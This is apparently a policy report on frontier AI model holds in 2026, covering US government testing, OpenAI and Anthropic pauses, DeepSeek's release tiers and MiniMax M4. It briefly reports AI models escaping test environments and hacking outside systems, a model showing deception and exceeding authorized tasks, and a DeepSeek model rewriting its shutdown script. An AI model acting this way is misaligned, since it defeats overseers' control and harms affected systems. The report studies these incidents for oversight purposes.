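A week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested while the government put the order into effect. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

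Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, arguing that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department why CAISI had also reportedly removed documents about its agreements with developers.

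Khanna also complained about turnover among CAISI's leaders. The administration had removed Collin Burns in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The publication ban wasn't complete. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, including its hacking ability, but CAISI's findings on GPT-5.6 remained unpublished.

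By November the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the center's independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). If political staff can influence the tests, a future hold will be weaker evidence that a model is dangerous.

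The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News reported on September 10 that it was still secret. By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued federal agencies over the secrecy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes the group's fear that the framework could hide manipulation and corruption. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

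The test questions should stay secret because a developer could train its model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. These reasons apply less to the general rules. Unless the rules are public, outsiders can't tell whether a developer delayed a model because it crossed the government's threshold, as a favor to officials, or because of the developer's own worries.

### Did the framework exempt Chinese models?

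The claim that the August framework exempts Chinese models has no traceable source. It appears in the web address of a page on AskFuzz, a site with machine-written news summaries, but the summary itself doesn't include the claim or attribute it to anyone. The page also gives two different sizes for Kimi K3 and mentions a June deadline for the framework, although the executive order's 60 days ran until August 1.

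The claim could be a garbled version of something true. The order refers to "AI developers" without mentioning their nationality, but its framework works only if a developer volunteers. A Chinese company is unlikely to give an American intelligence agency early access to its next model, so American officials would not test Chinese models before release even without an exemption. They can still test an open-weight model after its release, as they did with Kimi K3, but by then they can't hold it back.

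With or without a formal exemption, the American government can delay American models much more easily than Chinese ones. China's registration tests don't cover hacking or published weights. Cybersecurity testing may therefore delay a strong American model but not an equally strong Chinese one, even if their developers have the same risk appetite.

### What can a voluntary hold reveal about a company?

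OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but refusing would have been risky. Let D be what a developer loses by waiting, and ΔH the expected harm that the wait prevents. P is the expected cost of refusing, such as a later ban or worse relations with the government. As before, a is the weight the developer gives to harm. It agrees to wait if

D < a · ΔH + P.

If P is larger than D, every developer agrees, including one with a = 0.

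Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of P, the loss from a shutdown. Suppose OpenAI loses 1 unit for each day of delay, so D = 13. It would probably lose more per day from a shutdown after launch, because that would interrupt customers who already depend on the model. At 2 units a day, an 18-day shutdown would make P = 36. A developer that ignored harm would then agree to wait if it thought refusing had more than a 13/36 (about 36 percent) chance of leading to a shutdown.

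OpenAI didn't know how long either kind of hold would last, but when it began the limited preview, Fable had been offline for two weeks with no announced end. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and investors dislike the risk that officials could switch off a company's main product. P could easily have been larger than D, so we can infer almost nothing about OpenAI's risk appetite from its agreement.

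A refusal is also hard to interpret. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Amodei may have cared too little about the danger, or he may have believed Anthropic's statement that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. In that case he would have thought ΔH was close to zero, and even a very cautious developer would see no point in a hold that prevents no harm.

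OpenAI's objections are better evidence of its risk appetite than its agreement. The company rated the model High in hacking ability, but it thought its safeguards were good enough and wanted a broad release within weeks. This suggests it found the remaining expected harm acceptable, though it also had a commercial reason to want the restrictions lifted.

The early testing agreements are slightly better evidence of caution. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, long before the government shut down a model, so P was probably smaller. Even then, Biden's testing requirement was in force and the companies had reason to please officials. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed when the administration was already considering a review system for new models, which makes their motives harder to judge. Signing also required little of all five companies, because the agreements didn't oblige them to delay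 a release.

The American government had taken a largely hands-off approach to AI, but it accepted delays of two to three weeks for leading models because it feared cyberattacks. In 2023, Baidu's chatbot waited an estimated 107 to 168 days because Chinese officials feared forbidden speech. Both governments were still working out their procedures while the companies waited, so part of each delay was the time officials needed to decide what to test.

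## When have American developers held models back by their own decision?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held models back at least five times without any known government order. This count excludes GPT-5.6, which OpenAI limited at the government's request. Two of the holds stopped the release of a finished model, and the other three mainly interrupted training, which delays the company's next release.

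| Hold | Stated reason | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Leap in hacking ability | About two months from the announcement | Fable 5, June 9 |
| OpenAI, training pause and slower work on Astra (August) | A break-in by its models, and possible "Critical" hacking ability in Astra | Two weeks, longer for the largest training run | GPT-6 Astra, by September 11 |
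| OpenAI, second training pause (September) | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Training resumed October 1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Fell short in alignment tests | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra, mid-November |
| Anthropic, next generation of models (November) | Security and alignment below a new internal standard | At least six weeks | Training due to start in January |

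### Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability. They could use it to secure their own software through a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5, a public model of the same class, followed in June. It has safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

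Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a longer hold. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he wrote in October that the company first had models of this class in February and kept them from the public until it had stronger safeguards against hacking. That makes four months, but part of the time before April probably went on the testing and preparation that any new model needs, so the hold itself lasted between two and four months.

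### OpenAI's two training pauses

OpenAI's first hold followed preliminary test results for Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 7 the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking in its safety framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In June it had rated GPT-5.6 one level lower, at High. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can devise new attacks on well-defended targets and carry them out from start to finish when given only a general goal. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. Acting before the result was certain was the cautious choice, because a tester who fails to get an attack out of a model may not have tried the right method.

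Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added a second reason. In July, OpenAI models other than Astra had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems. In response, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. The pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned run was still on hold on August 18, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI later said it had used the time to isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and raise its alignment thresholds, and had then resumed smaller-scale work. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by September 11, at most five weeks after the first warning.

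Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking. Anthropic had earlier announced a limit on who could use Mythos, but that model was already finished.

On September 20 OpenAI paused again, stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training resumed on October 1 without live internet access, and a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI argued during the pause, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

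Both pauses followed accidents. An accident raises a developer's estimate of p, the chance of serious harm, and brings bad publicity and official attention. So even a company with a large risk appetite might stop for two weeks after its models broke into another company's systems.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. Persistence can easily lead to such behavior, since a persistent agent that lacks permission to open a file may look for another way in instead of giving up and reporting the problem.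 The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

This is the best evidence of caution among OpenAI's three holds. The model was weeks from release, and OpenAI held it back because of a test of its behavior rather than an accident. But the company was also under pressure, because technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day and a release that misbehaved soon afterwards would have been very badly timed.

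OpenAI never put GPT-6.1 Astra on general sale. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### What did Anthropic postpone in November?

News reports differed on what Amodei announced on November 30. Eadicicco (2026), in CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause in releases. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported a delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, combined the two accounts and reported a six-week delay in the release of the latest model.

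All of them were describing the same essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out four separate measures:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. This pause has no stated end date.
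- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

The six-week pause applies only to pretraining. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that the next generation required better alignment and better protection of the model's weights than it had at the time, not because of an incident. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic paused release for a more specific reason, having found that its classifiers were below the standard it wanted for more capable models.

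Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Dozens had moved in earlier months. The moves may slow Anthropic for longer than the six weeks will, since those people won't be working on the next model when pretraining starts.

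Outsiders can't easily check the pretraining delay. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to use the chips for later stages of training anyway, which would make the pause part of a normal cycle. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now have employee-like access at Anthropic. They would be better placed than anyone else outside the company to tell whether the chips sat idle, but nobody has published such a check.

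### Why Amodei opposes pausing alone

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. The November essay proposes a federal law requiring every American company to do this. The law could either limit the computing power that goes into AI research or block the training or deployment of a model until its safeguards match its capabilities. According to Johnson, Amodei prefers the second option because it rewards companies for building safer technology. He also wants the United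 States to try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

Until there is such a law, Amodei thinks American developers shouldn't halt on their own and let others take the lead. Anthropic had already acted on this view in February, when it withdrew its pledge of a pause similar to OpenAI's, arguing that the world ends up less safe if one developer stops while its competitors continue, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

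This may look inconsistent with a six-week delay that Anthropic took alone, but a short delay and a full stop carry different risks. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, illustrated the reasoning with rough figures. If Anthropic leads and moves quickly, there is a 20 percent chance of disaster. If a less careful company leads, the chance is 40 percent. Now add an assumption that slowing down would cut Anthropic's own figure to 10 percent, but would lose it the lead with probability s. The total risk of slowing down is

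0.4s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.3s.

This is below 20 percent only if s is less than one third. That is probably true for a six-week delay but probably not for a year's pause.

The 40 percent figure is the weak point. Every developer can tell itself that its competitors are more careless, and if they all do, they all keep racing. If the true figure were 20 percent no matter who led, the total would be 0.1 + 0.1s, and slowing down would be safer unless Anthropic was certain to lose the lead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic races for the lead to set a good example but induces others to race as well, and that the safety standard it sets is still far too low.

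OpenAI's experience also suggests that a developer can pause briefly on its own without falling far behind its competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman was discussing a pause coordinated with competitors in early September. OpenAI paused on its own within two weeks, and it still had the second-ranked model in November.

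### Were the holds marketing?

Calling a product too dangerous to sell can make people want it more. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who regard Anthropic's warnings as scaremongering to market its products. It notes that Anthropic released Fable to the public only two months after describing Mythos Preview as too dangerous for public release.

The short gap doesn't prove much, because Fable had additional safeguards. Whether Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed matters more. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

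Mythos's jump in the ability to produce working exploits supports Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public, because attackers need exploits that work. Defenders mainly need to know where the flaws are, so if Mythos was not much better at finding them, the organizations in Project Glasswing may have gained less from their early access than the publicity suggested.

A hold can also protect the public and advertise the model at the same time. Let m be the publicity value of holding a model back. The developer then holds it if

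V − a · p · L < m.

In the earlier example, the strong model had V = 10, p = 0.2 and L = 100, so a developer held it back only if a was above 0.5. If holding the model back brings publicity worth 4, the limit falls to (10 − 4) / 20 = 0.3. The developer with a = 0.4, who would have released the model, now holds it back and looks as careful as the one with a = 1. Publicity therefore makes a hold weaker evidence of a small risk appetite, even when the danger is real.

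This objection applies most to Mythos, because Anthropic could present the model's danger as proof of its quality. It applies less to OpenAI's holds. OpenAI in effect told businesses that GPT-6.1 Astra goes beyond its instructions, which few of them want in an agent. The Wall Street Journal also had that story before OpenAI's statement. The August pause drew attention to a break-in.

The November delay could have been good publicity for Anthropic, which had completed a record $81 billion stock market listing that month and whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress for new rules. But Amodei also admitted that the company's misuse classifiers weren't good enough, and it seems unlikely that he would say that for publicity.

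### What did the holds cost?

Holding back Mythos probably set its developer back the most. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and the release dates support him. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, and its strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws. If Anthropic had released Mythos publicly in February, it would have been more than four months ahead of GPT-5.6. Instead, Fable came out 30 days before GPT-5.6, and customers could use it for about 11 of those days because the government's order kept it offline for the rest.

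Amodei had a reason to emphasize the sacrifice, since he was answering a critic of Anthropic's safety record. The four-month delay also wasn't a total loss, because the company could use the models in its own work during that time.

OpenAI paused training twice, for two weeks and for 11 days, and delayed its largest planned run for longer. It is less clear how much time the company lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it did not fall far behind its usual schedule. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by two to three months, compared with an average of 2.0 months between OpenAI's earlier releases.

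A shortage of chips may also have reduced the revenue OpenAI gave up by holding the model back. By September 11, demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui. A better model attracts more users, but a company that is already turning customers away can't earn much from them. In the release rule, V is lower when there are no spare chips, so less concern about harm is enough to justify holding a model back.

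Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it. He estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of that lead. The delay may have shortened the lead over Chinese developers by less than six weeks, because better defenses against distillation and the new limits on rented chips were slowing Moonshot and Z.ai at the same time. Dearnaley thinks this made Anthropic and OpenAI less worried about China catching up.

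Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A one-day price change can have many causes, but this one gives no sign that investors expected the delay to do serious damage.

### Risks the companies accepted

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped from internal test environments. Johnson reports that some of them hacked into outside systems while trying to complete a task. The harm came during development, so a later release date would not have prevented it. Each company had judged its test environment secure enough for a powerful model. It either accepted a known risk or underestimated it, though underestimation becomes a less convincing explanation each time a model escapes. OpenAI hardened its training systems in August, but a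 research model still gained internet access in September.

Anthropic didn't follow OpenAI's pause in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause. Three months later, it decided that its alignment and security weren't good enough for the next generation of models. Both judgments could be right, since a more capable model needs stronger protection. But Anthropic's models were among those that had left their test environments, so it seems to have been somewhat overconfident in August.

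Using new models to speed up research carries its own risk, because models that people don't yet fully understand then help to build the next generation. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The 14-day wait is Anthropic's first limit on using new models this way. It is short, about a fifth of the average 2.4 months between the company's releases, though Amodei calls it an experiment and says it may get longer.

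Anthropic also accepts some offensive use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations noted reports in June that the company had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations. Holding back Mythos was therefore a decision about who should have a powerful hacking tool.

The dispute over OpenAI's safety staff bears on how reliable future decisions to hold models back will be. On October 9 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was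 how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell who is right. But OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from its researchers, and it confirmed that hold only 11 days before it announced the dismissals. The three said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about their case had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If so, managers will hear of fewer problems and will underestimate p, even if they are no more willing to accept harm than before.

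### Only the strongest models?

The five holds all fall in 2026 and all concern models at or near the frontier. OpenAI's record shows the same pattern. It released GPT-5.5 in April without any known voluntary hold, and in June it wanted a broad release of GPT-5.6 within weeks. It slowed a model by its own decision only in August, when it couldn't rule out the next level of hacking ability. The release rule predicts this for a developer with a constant risk appetite and increasingly capable models. The July break-in may also have made OpenAI more cautious, so capability may not explain all of the change.

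Two older exceptions are GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI withheld in 2019 because it considered the model too dangerous to release, and LaMDA, which Google kept from the public in 2021. Both models were weak by the standards of 2026, but they were advanced for their time, and nobody had much experience of what the public would do with them. Developers act on the danger they expect, which can be much larger than the actual danger.

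Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) don't appear to have announced a comparable hold in 2026. Axios reported in August that all the frontier AI companies had signed a letter about pacing the frontier, but signing a letter is much easier than holding back a model. Meta and SpaceXAI were still trying to catch up with the leaders in July, so they may have had less reason to hold a model back.

That explanation is less convincing for Google, which also had a model leave its test environment and whose Gemini models compete with the best. The day before Amodei published his essay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's recent gains to self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Anthropic had just restricted that practice, though only for 14 days at a time. Google may have a larger risk appetite than Anthropic or OpenAI, or more confidence in its safeguards. It may also have delayed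 models without announcing it, which would make it look less cautious than companies that announce their delays.

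## What have Chinese developers done as their models became more dangerous?

On December 3, 2026, two Chinese companies known for publishing model weights set limits on doing so. DeepSeek published a policy that lets it keep its most capable models closed. MiniMax launched its flagship model, M4, but weakened some of its hacking abilities and postponed releasing the weights until it had finished safety tests. Neither company appears to have restricted an earlier model for safety reasons. Rising capability probably explains much of the change, though officials, American competitors and investors also gave both companies reasons to be more careful, or to appear more careful.

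### How the two companies released earlier models

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter or resell a model. Its report on R1 explained the training in detail but included no tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. DeepSeek added safety tests in a revised version published in Nature that September. It rated the bare model's safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and warned that others could retrain an open model to remove its protections. By then the weights had been public for eight months, so the tests came too late to influence the release if DeepSeek ran them for the journal.

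DeepSeek also published a guide to how it builds and trains its models, partly to help people avoid the risks of improper use. The guide is useful for understanding a chatbot, but it doesn't establish what a hacker could do with the weights. Later the company commissioned Concordia AI to assess its V4-Pro-0813 model. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that Concordia published the results on November 25, 2026, eight days before the new policy.

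MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and M2.5 in February 2026, both with open weights. M2 ranked first among open models on an index from the tester Artificial Analysis. The company doesn't appear to have published tests for dangerous abilities with either model. It then withheld the weights of the next version, M2.7, at least at first. ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* calls this a strategic U-turn. The motive was probably commercial, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for access, and MiniMax had no known safety reason to withhold the weights.

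### What DeepSeek's policy requires

DeepSeek's 12-page document summarizes an internal policy on what the company calls systemic risks. It covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale) and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026), this includes models copying or improving themselves, seeking power or resisting changes to their goals.

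In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. For example, 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model able to deceive people may still have no tendency to do so. The lack of a harmful tendency is less reassuring when a model's weights are open, because anyone who downloads them can retrain the model and change its tendencies.

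DeepSeek must approve a model's hosted service and its weights separately. The hosted model runs behind filters on DeepSeek's servers, but those filters don't come with the downloaded weights. DeepSeek will therefore test without the filters any model whose weights it plans to publish. In Concordia's assessment, the DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

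The rules for publishing weights depend on how the model compares with other developers' models:

- **L1:** The model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can offer it online and publish the weights after its standard safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but is weaker than the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must compare its risk with a "red line", a level of danger that the company won't accept. It must also apply strict safeguards, test the model without filters, consider a phased release and get approval from its ethics committee.
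- **L3:** The model matches or beats the leading closed models. Its weights stay closed unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek documents it. The committee must approve this release too.

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts when necessary, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Several of those teams benefit when DeepSeek releases a model. The policy partly guards against this conflict of interest by keeping the people who run the safety tests independent of those who manage releases, but the final decision still belongs largely to insiders.

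With each release, DeepSeek will publish a model card that summarizes the test results and explains the decision to release the model. But the policy relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits. The company also doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model's safety margin, so outsiders won't be able to check the size of the margin it reports.

### One model through the tiers

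Suppose that DeepSeek finishes a new model and its experts score each dangerous ability out of 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | New model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 70 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 75 | 45 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 38 | L1 |

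The new model averages about 56, far below the leading closed model's 73, but it is slightly better at manipulation. One L3 result is enough to keep the weights closed, whatever the model's average, unless DeepSeek can document a safety margin.

If DeepSeek puts its red line for manipulation at 90 and wants a margin of at least 10 points, the model passes with a margin of 18, though it must also meet the L2 conditions for hacking. If the red line is at 80, the margin is only 8 points, and DeepSeek keeps the weights closed. It could still offer the model through its own website, since that is a separate decision and the filters there may reduce the risk enough.

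Where the red line is set therefore determines how strict the policy is at its highest level. DeepSeek takes its red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but its own experts judge how close a model has come to a red line.

### How a rival's release changes the limit

A week after DeepSeek scores its model, another company publishes weights with a hacking score of 75. DeepSeek's model, still at 70, falls from L2 to L1 in that area. Its hacking ability no longer requires DeepSeek to do a red-line analysis or get the committee's approval, although the model is as dangerous as before.

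A good argument for such a rule is that a developer that reaches a capability second adds less danger. In the release rule, p would then be the increase in the chance of serious harm. If the best open model scores 60 and creates a 6 percent chance of serious harm, publishing a model that scores 70 and raises the chance to 10 percent adds 4 percentage points. Once weights with a score of 75 are available, publishing the model that scores 70 adds almost nothing.

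But the argument assumes the models are interchangeable. A slightly weaker model could still add a lot of danger if it were much cheaper to run or easier to retrain, and DeepSeek is good at making models cheap to run.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If five developers in turn each release a model that raises the chance of serious harm by 4 percentage points, together they raise it by 20. DeepSeek seems aware of this problem, since its evaluators must record each danger's severity, likelihood, uncertainty, and both marginal and cumulative contribution to risk. But the cumulative figure doesn't factor into the L1 threshold. If the standard assessment doesn't catch the problem, a dangerous model could be released simply because a more dangerous one was already out.

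Closed models also affect the limit. If the leading closed model's manipulation score rises from 70 to 85, DeepSeek's model drops from L3 to L2 in that area. The policy compares DeepSeek's models with closed models that customers can use through an API, so a withheld model probably doesn't count. An American company that holds back a model may therefore keep DeepSeek's strictest tier in force for longer.

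If every developer followed DeepSeek's rule, someone would have compared each new best open-weight model with a red line before its release. But a single company without such a rule can release a better model without that comparison, which raises the limit for all the others.

### Rivals' releases in American frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework also takes rivals into account, but as an exception. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's.

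Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar exception, under which it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 it withdrew its pledge to pause, which gave rivals a larger role in its policy.

Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer doesn't have to meet the security requirements for a model if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption is reasonable, because there is little point in protecting a model's weights from theft when better ones are free.

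The main difference between DeepSeek's rule and the American exceptions is that DeepSeek's is automatic. OpenAI has to explain publicly why a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards, while a DeepSeek model can move to a lower tier with no announcement beyond its model card. OpenAI also promises to stay ahead of the competitor it is responding to, and DeepSeek makes no such promise for L1 models. However, DeepSeek has set conditions for publishing the weights of a frontier model, a decision OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoid by keeping their best models closed.

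### MiniMax M4

M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them at a time. MiniMax says it is at the frontier of Chinese and open models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* that the company also concedes M4 is well behind the most advanced foreign models.

*Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax noticed several dangerous abilities while training and testing M4. The model could break modern encryption designs that had survived expert review, and find and repair serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It could also combine several flaws to escape a test environment, take greater control of an outside computer and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its internal defenses in response.

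Antipov's headline describes an AI so dangerous that it attacked its own developers, which may be an exaggeration. Ma presents the attacks as an ability that M4 demonstrated during evaluations and training, and doesn't make clear whether anyone had told it to attack. If no one had, the attacks would show a tendency as well as an ability, in DeepSeek's terms.

The codebreaking attracted the most attention. MiniMax's head of AI safety said an M4 model broke several algorithms that cryptographers had submitted to NIST, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026). This is less alarming than it sounds, because NIST chooses encryption standards through public competitions in which experts try to break one another's entries, and many entries never come into use.

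MiniMax had already published papers and code for its codebreaking results on November 20, including solutions to 55 public challenge problems that had no published answer. But the work concerned research designs and past competition entries, not the standards that protect bank data and messages, as TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) points out. CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) credits the results to a separate internal model called MIM, so it is unclear how much of the codebreaking M4 can do.

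MiniMax offers different versions of M4 to different users. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* describes the terms for the weights and for a special cybersecurity edition, and Ma adds that only Chinese institutions can get access to the restricted abilities.

| Version | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| M4 with weaker hacking abilities | Anyone, through MiniMax's API and subscriptions |
| M4 Cyber edition | Approved research institutions in China |
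| M4 weights | Nobody until MiniMax and outside testers finish their evaluations, which the company hopes will take weeks |
| MIM | MiniMax, plus qualified researchers who apply for access |

MiniMax's staged release was similar to Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, except that Anthropic offered no public access at first, while MiniMax sold a weakened version from the first day.

Under DeepSeek's policy, MiniMax's M4 would probably fall into L2 if its hacking ability matched its overall standing, which is among the best open models but behind the best closed ones. MiniMax's plan to test first and publish later resembles what DeepSeek would require for that tier. But the tiers depend on each dangerous ability separately, so M4's general ranking isn't enough to determine its tier.

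When MiniMax publishes the weights, how much hacking ability users get will depend on how it weakened the public version. If it used a filter on its servers, anyone who downloads M4 will get the full ability. If it changed the model through training, the restriction will come with the weights, although a skilled user may be able to undo some of it. A useful outside evaluation would therefore test the exact weights that MiniMax intends to publish and try to restore the lost abilities.

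The delay also has a commercial benefit for MiniMax, because nobody else can sell access to M4 until the weights are released. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping the weights back for a few weeks loses MiniMax 2 units of goodwill among developers but gains it 3 units from the lack of competition. MiniMax comes out 1 unit ahead, so even a developer that ignored harm would wait. The weakened hacking abilities are better evidence of caution, since they make the product worse for some paying customers.

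### Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent

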